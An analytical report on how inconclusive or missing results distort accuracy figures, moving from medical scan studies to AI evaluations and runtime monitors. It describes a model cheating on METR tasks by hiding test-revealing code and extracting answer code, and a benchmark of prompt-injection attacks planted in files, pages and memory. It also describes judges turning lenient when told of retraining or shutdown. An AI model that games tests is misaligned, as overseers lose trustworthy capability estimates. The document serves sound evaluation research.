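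Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, proposed a rule they call intention to diagnose. If the reference standard shows that a patient with an unreadable scan has the disease, the scan counts as a false negative. If the patient turns out not to have it, the scan counts as a false positive. Every unclear result is thus an error, whatever the truth was. (A few later papers state the rule the wrong way round, but a healthy patient cannot be a false negative.)

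Only 26 of the 120 studies reported enough detail for the calculation, and these covered 2,298 patients. Schuetz and colleagues combined the results of the 26 studies twice, once without the unreadable scans and once using the new rule.

| | Unreadable scans dropped | Unreadable scans counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Area under the curve | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive scan | 9.1 | 4.4 |
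| Likelihood ratio of a negative scan | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The area under the curve summarises accuracy across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The change in the last row is probably the most important, because doctors use the scan mainly to rule out disease. About half the patients in these studies had narrowed arteries. For a patient with those odds, a negative scan leaves a 2 percent chance of disease on the first calculation and 8 percent on the second.

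The rule has gained some acceptance. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) recommend it to radiologists in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later analysis of the same kind of scan, uses it as a worst case. One attraction of the rule is that researchers cannot improve their results by excluding difficult scans.

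But no doctor could follow the rule with a real patient, because counting an unreadable scan as the wrong result requires already knowing whether the patient is ill. Doctors therefore can't use the resulting predictive values and likelihood ratios to interpret a positive or negative scan. In the bladder study, the rule gives a positive predictive value of 56 percent (130 out of 232), yet 130 of the 131 patients with a positive scan had cancer. The 8 percent above has the same defect because it includes patients whose scans were unreadable, and no doctor would have told those patients that their scan was negative.

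Counting every unclear result as wrong makes more sense as one end of a range. Counting every unclear result as correct gives the other end. For the bladder scans, the two counts give a sensitivity of 88 to 95 percent and a specificity of 83 to 100 percent. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values possible whatever verdicts the unclear scans would have received. The range for specificity is wider because most of the unclear scans belonged to people without cancer. Reporting both ends lets readers see how much the figures depend on the unclear scans, without anyone having to guess what those scans would have shown.

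Counting unreadable scans as errors can also hide where a problem lies. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* reports that 14 of its studies used older scanners with fewer than 64 rows of detectors. Those studies supplied most of the non-diagnostic results, and counting these conservatively, as errors, lowered the scan's overall sensitivity and specificity. A hospital with a modern scanner needs to know how often modern scanners produce unreadable scans and how accurate the readable ones are, but it cannot work out either from the combined figure.

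How much an unreadable result matters depends on what the test is for. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) examines the scan in people about to have a heart valve replaced, where the aim is to rule out narrowed arteries. Of 285 arteries, 78 were unreadable. Including them cut the positive predictive value from 56 to 27 percent and overall accuracy from 87 to 66 percent. The negative predictive value stayed at 95 percent, which is what would happen if the researchers counted the unreadable arteries as positive. A clear negative was therefore as reliable as before, but more than a quarter of the arteries needed another test.

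### When dropping results does no harm

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that intention to diagnose overcorrects. They argue that dropping unclear results does not always inflate accuracy, and that when it does not, counting them as errors makes a good test look worse than it is.

Their argument depends on why the results are missing. Stahlmann and colleagues trace the three patterns of missing results described earlier to a 1986 paper by Begg, Greenes and Iglewicz. The monitor from the first section can illustrate how each pattern affects the figures. It judged 1,000 runs, caught 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 95 of the 950 safe ones. Suppose that some of the logs had been lost before the monitor could judge them, and that an analyst drops every run without a log. In all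 three patterns, the lost logs include a random fifth of those from safe runs.

| Logs lost from unsafe runs | Unsafe runs left (caught, missed) | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Share of runs that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none from safe runs either | 40, 10 | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| A fifth, at random | 32, 8 | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Three fifths, at random | 16, 4 | 80% | 17% | 2.6% |
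| A fifth, mostly runs the monitor would have missed | 38, 2 | 95% | 33% | 5% |
| A fifth, all of them runs the monitor would have caught | 30, 10 | 75% | 28% | 5% |

Specificity is 90 percent throughout. When the same share of logs goes missing from safe and unsafe runs, purely by chance, dropping them makes the estimates somewhat less precise but does not bias them. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".

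When unsafe runs lose more of their logs, sensitivity and specificity are still correct, because each is calculated within one group, safe or unsafe, and the loss within each group is random. But the analyst estimates that 2.6 percent of runs were unsafe when the true figure is 5 percent, and the positive predictive value is also wrong. The error in the base rate is serious for a company that wants to know how often its agents misbehave, and the company can't detect it from the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. Correcting it is fairly simple if investigators have established what happened in every run, including those with no log. They can take the base rate from all 1,000 runs and the monitor's sensitivity and specificity from the runs it judged.

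In the last two rows, whether a result is lost depends on the verdict the monitor would have given. The reported sensitivity can therefore be too high or too low, and nothing in the surviving data shows the error.

In an intermediate case, the loss depends on something that somebody measured. Suppose 30 of the 50 unsafe runs took place on quiet servers, where the monitor catches 28, and 20 on busy servers, where it catches 12. Half of the logs from the busy servers then go missing at random. Among the surviving runs, the monitor caught 28 of 30 on quiet servers and 6 of 10 on busy ones, for a total of 34 out of 40, or 85 percent. An analyst who knows which servers were busy can count each surviving run from a busy server twice, which gives 40 out of 50, the correct 80 percent. This method is called inverse probability weighting, and Stahlmann and colleagues list it among the options for missing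 test results. If nobody recorded how busy the servers were, the analyst can't detect or correct the error.

Statisticians call results "missing at random" when their loss depends only on things the researchers know, such as how busy a server was or whether the patient turned out to be ill. The name is confusing because the losses need not look random. All other missing results are "missing not at random".

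Ma and colleagues compared the methods by simulating a test with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. They generated 5,000 sets of 30 studies for each of three scenarios. When a tenth of the results were missing from both sick and healthy patients, dropping them gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity. Intention to diagnose gave a sensitivity of about 61 percent and a specificity of about 79 percent, which are 12.6 and 11.9 percent below their true values. When sick and healthy patients had different rates of missing results, dropping them still gave the right sensitivity and specificity but the wrong prevalence, as in the third row of the table above.

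They then reanalysed the 26 heart-scan studies. Their own statistical model gave a sensitivity of 98.0 percent and a specificity of 87.5 percent, almost the same as the results from dropping the unreadable scans. The intention-to-diagnose approach gave 91.7 and 76.2 percent.

This is weaker support for dropping results than it looks. In all three simulated scenarios, the chance of a missing result depended only on whether the patient was ill, and dropping is known to work under that condition. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that when the condition fails, the size and direction of the error are hard to predict. Their model for the heart scans makes the same assumption as dropping does, so the agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either. The assumption is also doubtful for heart scans. If calcium also makes the readable scans harder to judge, the unreadable ones would have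 produced mistakes at a higher rate, and leaving them out makes the scan look more accurate than it is.

For valid inconclusive results, the assumption fails almost by definition. A middling score is inconclusive because of the score itself, and middling scores are the most likely to be misclassified if someone forces a verdict. Dropping them removes the hardest cases and so raises the measured accuracy. Ma and colleagues' defence therefore applies at most to uninterpretable results, such as failed scans and lost logs, and only if the failures were unrelated to what the test would have found.

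Pavlou and colleagues describe studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg as a possible example of hard cases being left out. One study of scans by emergency doctors enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. Other studies, which did not enroll patients in turn, reported a sensitivity of 100 percent and specificities of about 92 to 100 percent. They suggest that these other studies may have excluded ambiguous results, complicated cases or patients who were hard to scan. The comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

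Schuetz's group and Ma's disagree partly about what the figures are for. Someone deciding whether to order a scan wants to know how often it will lead to a correct answer, and an unreadable scan doesn't lead to one. Someone trying to improve how radiologists read the images wants to know how accurate they are on readable images. Intention to diagnose comes closer to answering the first question, and dropping unclear results comes closer to answering the second. Neither method answers its question exactly, since a radiologist forced to judge an unclear scan would be right some of the time. Ma and colleagues also point out that researchers can reasonably ignore a missing result if the doctor repeats the test, because the patient then gets an answer.

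### What researchers report

None of these calculations is possible unless a study reports its unclear results. The main reporting checklist for such studies is STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. Under item 15 of the 2015 version, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results from both the test under study and the reference standard. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* encourages them to always report how many there were and why they occurred. It cites rates of up to 40 percent for some tests.

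The STARD item requires researchers to disclose how they handled unclear results but lets them choose the method. Its explanation lists the options already described, from ignoring the results to counting them all as errors, and suggests that clinical practice may guide the choice. Stahlmann and colleagues think this is too weak. They think STARD should stress that the method of analysis matters and recommend something better than the simple options.

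Many researchers did not even disclose their unclear results. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked studies against the original version of the checklist. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35 percent) explicitly reported their unclear and missing results. The share varied from 0 to 66 percent between reviews. Some of that variation may come from reviewers interpreting the checklist item differently, so the 35 percent is a rough figure. Reporting has not obviously improved since. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a 2020 review of ultrasound studies in acute care, in which only about a third reported how they had handled such results.

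Such a low figure also makes the problem harder to study. Schuetz and colleagues could use fewer than a quarter of the heart-scan studies they found, and the studies that reported their unreadable scans properly may have been better run than the rest.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend that researchers report valid inconclusive results on their original scale, before any grouping, and split them by reference standard result. They want the separate list of failed and missing tests split the same way where possible. Readers who disagree with the researchers' method can then recalculate the results. The six numbers in the bladder table are enough to calculate every figure given above for that scan.

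In a 2023 review of 110 articles on missing and inconclusive results, Stahlmann and colleagues advise researchers to work out in advance why results might be unclear and to state in the study plan how they will handle them. They suggest treating uninterpretable results much like missing ones, but treating valid inconclusive results differently. They also recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds, especially when unclear results are common.

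For missing results, they favour more flexible methods than filling every gap with "positive" or "negative". In multiple imputation, for example, the analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, analyses each completed version and combines the answers. The spread between the versions shows how much uncertainty the gaps have added. Filling each gap once, with a fixed value, tends to make the result look more certain than it is. Multiple imputation still usually assumes that whether a result is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded.

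Stahlmann and colleagues do not name a best method, because nobody had systematically compared the methods under different conditions. Researchers had hardly used the more advanced ones. Only seven of the articles supplied their analysis code and five offered a software package, and some of the links no longer worked. Most studies still dropped their unclear results or counted them as positive or negative.

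## AI evaluation scores that depend on how unclear runs are counted

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR counted the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

METR's 50% time horizon is a score based on a collection of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. A model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, so a model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

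| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

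A run in which the model cheats is good evidence about its conduct but inconclusive about its skill, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, since the model did not do the task as set. But if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an estimate that is too low could make the model seem safer than it is.

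Discarding the cheating runs removed every run on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it was not a neutral compromise. An invented example with ten runs at each task length shows the problem.

| Task length | Solved honestly | Failed honestly | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the 12 cheating runs count as failures, the model succeeds on half of the eight-hour runs, so its time horizon is eight hours. If they count as successes, the model succeeds on 70 percent of the eight-hour runs and all of the 64-hour ones, and its success rate never falls to half. If the evaluator discards them, the eight-hour rate is 5 out of 8, or 63 percent, and no 64-hour runs remain. The time horizon is then above eight hours, but the evaluator can't tell how far above. Models probably cheat mostly on hard tasks in real evaluations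 too, because they have less to gain from cheating on tasks they can solve.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating, and any cheating it missed counts as honest success in all three. METR also believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still had to assess the risk, and it concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

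### How a run becomes inconclusive

Missing records are a more common cause of inconclusive results than cheating, and *AgentS4D* gives unusually full figures for them. This benchmark tests whether planted instructions can lead an AI agent into unsafe behaviour while it does office work. The researchers built 328 cases from 76 ordinary tasks and hid an attack in each, for example in an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. In July 2026 they ran every case once on each of 20 configurations, each pairing one of five models with one of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and working memory. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, 1,971 safe and 128 inconclusive.

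A program reached these verdicts in two steps. It first searched a run's records for signs of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance, such as a protected value in an outgoing email. If it found one, it labelled the run unsafe, even if other records were missing. If it found none, it checked whether the records needed for that case had survived, a step the researchers call the evidence-integrity gate. It labelled the run safe if they had and inconclusive if they had not.

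Of the 128 inconclusive runs, 97 were inconclusive because the evaluators' software failed to export the files from the agent's workspace. In another 14 the agent's turn failed, in nine the session record was missing, and in eight the agent's tools were unavailable. All of these results are uninterpretable in the medical sense, because the test itself did not work properly. In some cases an attempted command is enough for a verdict of "unsafe", so a command log may be sufficient without the files. In cases about leaked data, the evidence is often in the output, which the failed exports lost.

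The gate is sensible, but it can skew the statistics because one surviving piece of evidence is enough to label a run "unsafe", whereas "safe" requires all the necessary records. Suppose the export fails in 100 runs, 60 of which were unsafe, and the program can identify 40 of those 60 from the command logs. It labels those 40 unsafe and the other 60 runs inconclusive. The true unsafe rate is 60 percent, but dropping the inconclusive runs overstates it as 100 percent (40 out of 40), and keeping them in the total understates it as 40 percent (40 out of 100).

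*AgentS4D* uses both methods, for different rates. Its headline figure, the attack success rate, is the share of all 6,560 runs that were unsafe, or 68.0 percent. That total includes the 128 inconclusive runs, so the rate treats them as if they had not been unsafe. Two other rates exclude them. The safe handling rate is the share of conclusive runs in which the agent met the attack, or evidently defended itself against it, and did nothing unsafe, which was 1,428 of 6,432, or 22.2 percent. The conditional attack success rate is the number of unsafe runs as a share of those 1,428 runs and the unsafe runs combined, or 75.8 percent.

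The conditional rate also leaves out 543 safe runs in which nobody could confirm that the agent had encountered the attack. In 489 of them, the agent seems to have bypassed the file, page or tool that contained the attack, so it is reasonable to exclude them. In the other 54, the records did not show whether the agent had encountered the attack, so these runs were inconclusive about exposure even though they were clearly judged safe.

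### Worst-case bounds

A reader who does not want to guess about the 128 runs can calculate the lowest and highest rates they allow. If none of them was unsafe, the rate is 4,461 out of 6,560, or 68.0 percent. If all of them were, it is 4,589 out of 6,560, or 70.0 percent. In general:

lowest rate = unsafe runs ÷ all runs

highest rate = (unsafe runs + inconclusive runs) ÷ all runs

The gap between the two always equals the inconclusive share, here 2 percent. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. Analysts first work out what the data establish without any assumption about the missing cases, then see how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the bladder scans, investigators knew who had cancer, and the bounds covered the verdicts the unclear scans might have received, whereas for *AgentS4D* the unknown is what the agents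 did.

These bounds differ from a confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which cases were chosen. Running twice as many cases would narrow a confidence interval, but if 2 percent of the new runs also lacked records, the bounds would stay 2 points apart. Only better records or further investigation can bring the bounds closer together.

The choice of cases adds more uncertainty to the overall *AgentS4D* result than the missing records do. The researchers' 95 percent interval for the conditional rate runs from 72.1 to 79.5 percent, a width of more than 7 points. The worst-case bounds for the same rate are 73.5 and 76.3 percent, less than 3 points apart, even after allowing for the 54 runs in which exposure was unclear. The 128 runs would not change a reader's view of the overall result.

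Comparisons between configurations are more sensitive to how unclear runs are counted. Two configurations ran Qwen3.7-Plus in different harnesses, and each had 152 unsafe runs out of 328.

| Qwen3.7-Plus in | Unsafe | Safe | Inconclusive | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 152 | 167 | 9 | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Code | 152 | 154 | 22 | 46.3% | 53.0% |

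OpenClaw and Claude Code tie at 46.3 percent on the headline rate. OpenClaw looks better on the conditional rate, at 58.0 percent against 60.8. But OpenClaw has 13 more safe runs and Claude Code has 13 more inconclusive ones, so OpenClaw's apparent advantage could come entirely from better record-keeping. The counts are compatible with anything from Claude Code being 2.7 points safer to 6.7 points less safe.

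With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the choice of denominator reverses the ranking of the same two harnesses. Claude Code had 251 unsafe runs and 13 inconclusive ones, while OpenClaw had 254 unsafe and 2 inconclusive. Claude Code's unsafe share was slightly lower than OpenClaw's as a percentage of all runs (76.5 percent against 77.4) but higher as a percentage of conclusive runs (79.7 percent against 77.9). The bounds are 76.5 to 80.5 percent for Claude Code and 77.4 to 78.0 percent for OpenClaw. Claude Code's range contains OpenClaw's, so these runs cannot show which harness was safer with this model.

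Larger differences remain however the missing records are counted. Within OpenClaw, Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in at most 49.1 percent of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in at least 77.4 percent. A different set of cases might narrow that gap.

### Narrowing the range

Most analysts will want a single best estimate as well as bounds, and the simplest is the rate among conclusive runs, 69.4 percent. That estimate is right if the inconclusive runs were unsafe as often as the conclusive ones, but there are reasons to doubt that they were.

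Only 11 of the 128 inconclusive runs (9 percent) completed their task, compared with 97 percent of unsafe runs and 91 percent of safe ones, so the inconclusive runs were very unlike a random sample of all runs. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the program that checks completion needs the agent's output and would count a finished task as incomplete if the export failed. But the inconclusive runs were also unevenly spread across harnesses. Claude Code ran only a quarter of the cases but accounted for 61 of the 128 inconclusive runs, compared with about 32 if runs had been lost at random.

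An analyst can use the completion figures to refine the estimate. Among runs with a clear verdict, 71 percent of those that completed the task were unsafe, compared with 40 percent of those that did not. If the inconclusive runs followed the same pattern, about 54 of the 128 were unsafe and the overall rate was 68.8 percent, slightly lower than the 69.4 percent found by dropping them. This adjustment assumes that, among runs with the same completion status, missing records were unrelated to safety. The evidence-integrity gate makes that doubtful, because some runs with missing records received a verdict only because they were unsafe.

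The dispute here is over less than a percentage point. The same steps would matter much more in an evaluation that lost a fifth of its records, and the bounds would show that at a glance.

### Scoring failures as zero, or leaving them out

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for specifying benchmarks and the software that runs them. When an AI system crashes, times out or returns output in the wrong format, the software stores an empty score, which distinguishes the failure from a valid but wrong answer. The software counts empty scores as zero in the average so that failed examples are not left out of the result.

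Their sample report has 100 examples, of which 96 are valid, two have invalid output and two ended in execution errors. The overall score is 0.86, with the four failures counted as zero. Because the report gives the separate counts, a reader can work out that the valid examples averaged about 0.90, and that the overall score could have been at most 0.90 even if all four failures had been perfect answers. Counting failures as zero does little harm here, since readers who disagree with that choice can recalculate the score.

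Counting a failed run as zero is strict when the test measures something useful, such as extracting the total from an invoice, because a developer whose system crashes loses points and has a reason to fix it. The same rule, even in identical software, is lenient when the test measures a dangerous skill, because every crash makes the model look less dangerous.

Under this rule, a model's score can also reflect errors the model didn't cause. Benchy's execution errors include failures by the company that hosts the model, which may have nothing to do with the model's ability. Daniel and colleagues do handle faults in the test itself separately. If the data file is broken or an expected answer has the wrong format, the whole run stops without a score.

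In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models and two agents to build web applications from real users' requests, and scored the results on 24 measures. When a measure produced no valid score for an application, they left that application out of the average instead of counting it as zero. They argue that zeros would badly distort their scores, which express how far a model is from the average, and that the number of unscorable cases differed little between models.

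They sorted the unscorable cases into four groups by hand, and leaving a case out is fairer in some groups than in others. Most cases had nothing to score, such as an application without any images on a measure of image quality. The measure doesn't apply there, and a zero would penalize the model for leaving out something that perhaps nobody asked for. In other cases an external testing tool failed, sometimes because it timed out or could not display the page.

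In the remaining groups, the application was often at fault. Some models had repeated a single character for hundreds of thousands of tokens, which left the judging model unable to follow its instructions. Some pages never finished loading or closed immediately. A user would call these failures, but the averages exclude them, so the worst output lowers a model's score less than mediocre output would.

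Similar numbers of exclusions can also leave samples of very different sizes. On the measure of media quality, 1,549 of the 1,572 applications from one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 were unscorable, as were 1,501 from another. Those totals differ by only about 3 percent, but the first version's average is based on 23 applications and the second's on 71. Both samples are small for judging a model.

### When the judge refuses

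How unclear runs are counted matters most when a large share of the results is missing. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether language models can screen protein sequences for toxins, using safe stand-ins for hazardous sequences mixed with harmless controls. For each sequence, they classified the outcome as an answer, a refusal, a technical failure or no recorded response.

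In a test with 100 toxin stand-ins and 100 controls, DeepSeek-v4-flash detected 78 percent of the stand-ins, counting only the 135 sequences for which the researchers had a response. If the other 65 count as "allow", as they would in a system that lets through anything the screen hasn't stopped, detection falls to 54 percent.

Refusals had a far larger effect. A second test used 844 sequences, 482 of them toxin stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 399 of the 482 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 368. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence and allowed all 482. Ali and colleagues report detection rates with refusals left out and with refusals counted as warnings. Readers can also use their counts to calculate the rates if a refusal lets the sequence through.

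| Toxin stand-ins detected | Refusals let through | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 28.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The outer columns give the worst-case bounds, which for Sonnet cover most of the possible range. The figure that leaves out refusals, 2.4 percent, describes only the 83 toxin stand-ins that Sonnet assessed, of which it flagged two. Neither 2.4 percent nor 83.2 percent measures Sonnet's ability to recognise toxins.

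A refusal was informative, though. Opus declined 76 percent of the toxin stand-ins but only 7 percent of the controls, so a refusal had a likelihood ratio of 11.5. That is stronger evidence than an "unsafe" verdict from the invented monitor, which had a ratio of 8. Sonnet also declined 38 percent of the harmless controls, so its refusals had a ratio of only 2.2. Ali and colleagues regard a refusal as a policy response that happens to correlate with hazard, not as proof that the model examined the sequence. If a company's system blocks every sequence that the judge refuses to assess, however, the right-hand column shows how many toxins the system would stop, whatever the reason. It would also block 38 percent of harmless sequences with Sonnet as the judge and 8 percent with Opus.

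### A parser that always finds a verdict

Some evaluations report no inconclusive results because their software does not allow any. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI judge becomes more lenient when it learns that its verdicts have consequences. Three judge models assessed the same 1,520 responses under four conditions. In one, the prompt mentioned no consequences. In each of the others, it described one consequence for the model under test: retraining after low scores, permanent shutdown after low scores, or wide release after high scores. The design called for 18,240 judgments, each either "safe" or "unsafe".

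Judges do not always answer in the required format, so the researchers wrote a program that tries four methods in turn:

1. It looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe" on the verdict line.
2. It searches for variants such as "not safe".
3. It uses the judge's score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 becomes "unsafe" and a score of 4 or 5 becomes "safe".
4. If nothing has worked, it sends the judge's text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which must choose one of the two labels.

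The first two steps mostly repair formatting, which is harmless. The fourth can force a verdict. If a judge gave a score of 3 and wrote that it could not tell, its answer would reach this step, and another model would choose a verdict for it. Gupta and colleagues report that the program found a verdict in all 18,240 judgments and that they excluded none. This 100 percent coverage shows only that the program always produced a label, since the judges may not always have reached a view. A count of the labels from each step would have let readers tell the difference.

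Their detailed results also do not match the reported total. For one judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the results under the three conditions with consequences add up to 3,460 judgments instead of the planned 4,560, leaving about a quarter unaccounted for. One group of 150 responses has only 129 judgments, and one group of 80 has only nine.

The gaps in this judge's data are large compared with the effects under study. On the two safety benchmarks, the biggest shift Gupta and colleagues found was 9.8 percentage points, for this judge, and most were much smaller, while the group with 129 judgments is missing 14 percent of its data. On a third benchmark, which tests general answer quality, this judge shifted by 30 points in one group, but that figure is based on only ten of a planned 80 judgments. The main finding doesn't depend on this judge alone. The other two judges have complete counts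 on both safety benchmarks, and the share of borderline HarmBench responses they labelled unsafe fell by 4 to 7 points when the prompt mentioned consequences. On the other safety benchmark, one of the two showed no such leniency.

### What reporting standards ask for

Medical researchers have had an explicit instruction to report indeterminate results since 2015, even if many ignore it. The equivalent guidance for AI evaluations covers related topics but includes no such instruction.

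In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and developed 28 criteria. Reviewers give a full point, half a point or no points for each criterion. The standard assesses how developers report an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

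Under the standard, developers should report how many questions the model was given, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty. If they used only part of a longer test, they should explain how they chose that part. They should also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they set those thresholds in advance. In one example answer, a score below 60 percent is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it is present and means further testing is needed. An evaluation can therefore meet the standard and still be inconclusive.

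The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues has no criterion for reporting inconclusive runs, including how many runs failed, how many answers the grader could not score and how the developer counted them. One of its example answers says that testing "included all 48 questions" in the test. That statement would still be true if the grader had failed on ten of them. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary work for developers, but this criterion would add little, since an evaluator already has to decide how to handle missing scores before calculating an average.

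Besides confidence intervals, the AAIMES Network asks evaluators to report limitations and possible sources of error. It warns that an AI judge that counts refusals may misclassify them systematically and bias the result. It recommends that people check a sample of the judge's decisions and that evaluators disclose how much checking they did. The network does not ask for a count of inconclusive runs, though one would fit under this advice.

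The network's example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right shows what such a count would add. The network gives a range of 74 to 89 percent for that score, to allow for chance in the choice of questions. If the test had contained 110 questions and the grader had failed on ten, the score could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent, depending on those ten answers. Allowing for chance at both ends would widen that range to about 67 to 90 percent.

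*AgentS4D* includes enough detail for a complete report, but its summary gives only the number of unsafe runs and the total. The essential counts fit in one table.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 68.0% |
| Safe: the agent recognised the attack and defended itself | 356 | 5.4% |
| Safe: the agent met the attack, with no sign of a deliberate defence | 1,072 | 16.3% |
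| Safe: no confirmation that the agent met the attack | 543 | 8.3% |
| Inconclusive: workspace files not exported | 97 | 1.5% |
| Inconclusive: agent's turn failed | 14 | 0.2% |
| Inconclusive: session record missing | 9 | 0.1% |
| Inconclusive: agent's tools unavailable | 8 | 0.1% |
| All planned runs | 6,560 | 100% |

A few lines of text would complete it:

- The unsafe rate lies between 68.0 and 70.0 percent, whatever happened in the inconclusive runs, and is 69.4 percent among the conclusive ones.
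- The yield was 98.0 percent overall and ranged from 93.3 to 100 percent between configurations.
- Of the inconclusive runs, 11 completed their task and 61 used the Claude Code harness.

The report should also state how many runs the evaluators repeated. When the *AgentS4D* software resumes an interrupted batch, it keeps earlier results only if they were conclusive, so the final count of inconclusive runs may be lower than the original count.

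## Monitors that answer true, false or not yet known

The inconclusive runs in *AgentS4D* came from missing records and failed tools. A monitor that watches an agent during a run can have a complete record and still be unable to return true or false, because the run is not over. If an agent has only opened a customer database, nobody can say yet whether it will keep the data private.

Computer scientists study this problem in a field called runtime verification. An engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a monitor that reads each new event in the log and updates its verdict. An older technique, model checking, examines everything a system could do, which requires a complete description of the system. A runtime monitor needs only the events of one run, so it also works on systems that nobody can fully describe, such as language models.

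### Rules about time

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- "Always A" means that A holds now and at every later point.
- "Eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later point.
- "A until B" means that B happens at some point, and that A holds at every point before it.

The rule "no export of data without prior consent" becomes "no export until consent". A strict "until" also requires that consent eventually comes, so an agent that never asked for consent and never exported anything would break the rule. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until" that does not require consent to come.

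The standard meaning of these operators assumes a run that goes on for ever, but a monitor has only seen the beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by allowing three verdicts:

- The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the rule.
- The verdict is false if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

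They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts, "violated" and "not violated", would mislead because it reports "not violated" both when a violation could still happen and when it no longer can. Their example is a program that must not start parallel tasks before it has finished setting itself up. The consent rule has the same form, and two short runs show how the verdict develops.

| Run | Event | Verdict after the event |
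|---|---|---|
| First | The agent opens the customer database | Inconclusive |
| First | The customer consents | True |
| First | The agent exports the data | True |
| Second | The agent opens the customer database | Inconclusive |
| Second | The agent exports the data | False |
| Second | The customer consents | False |

After the agent opens the database, the verdict is not yet known, because the agent could still wait for consent or export the data at once. In the first run, the verdict becomes "true" when consent is given, because nothing afterwards can break the rule. In the second run, it becomes "false" when the agent exports the data, because later consent cannot undo the violation. The monitor reaches "true" or "false" at the earliest event that makes the verdict certain, and it can stop there because neither verdict ever changes.

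A monitor can reach a final "true" even when the agent does more than the rule's writer meant to allow. In the first run, one consent covers every later export to any recipient. A company that wanted separate consent for each item would write "always, if the agent exports an item, the customer has already consented to the export of that item". That rule can become false at any export, but it cannot become true while the run continues, because an export without consent could still follow.

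The monitor's verdict depends on every possible continuation, however unlikely, so an agent about to export the data gets the same "inconclusive" verdict as one that has gone idle. The verdict therefore doesn't measure probability. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat this third verdict as the absence of a truth value.

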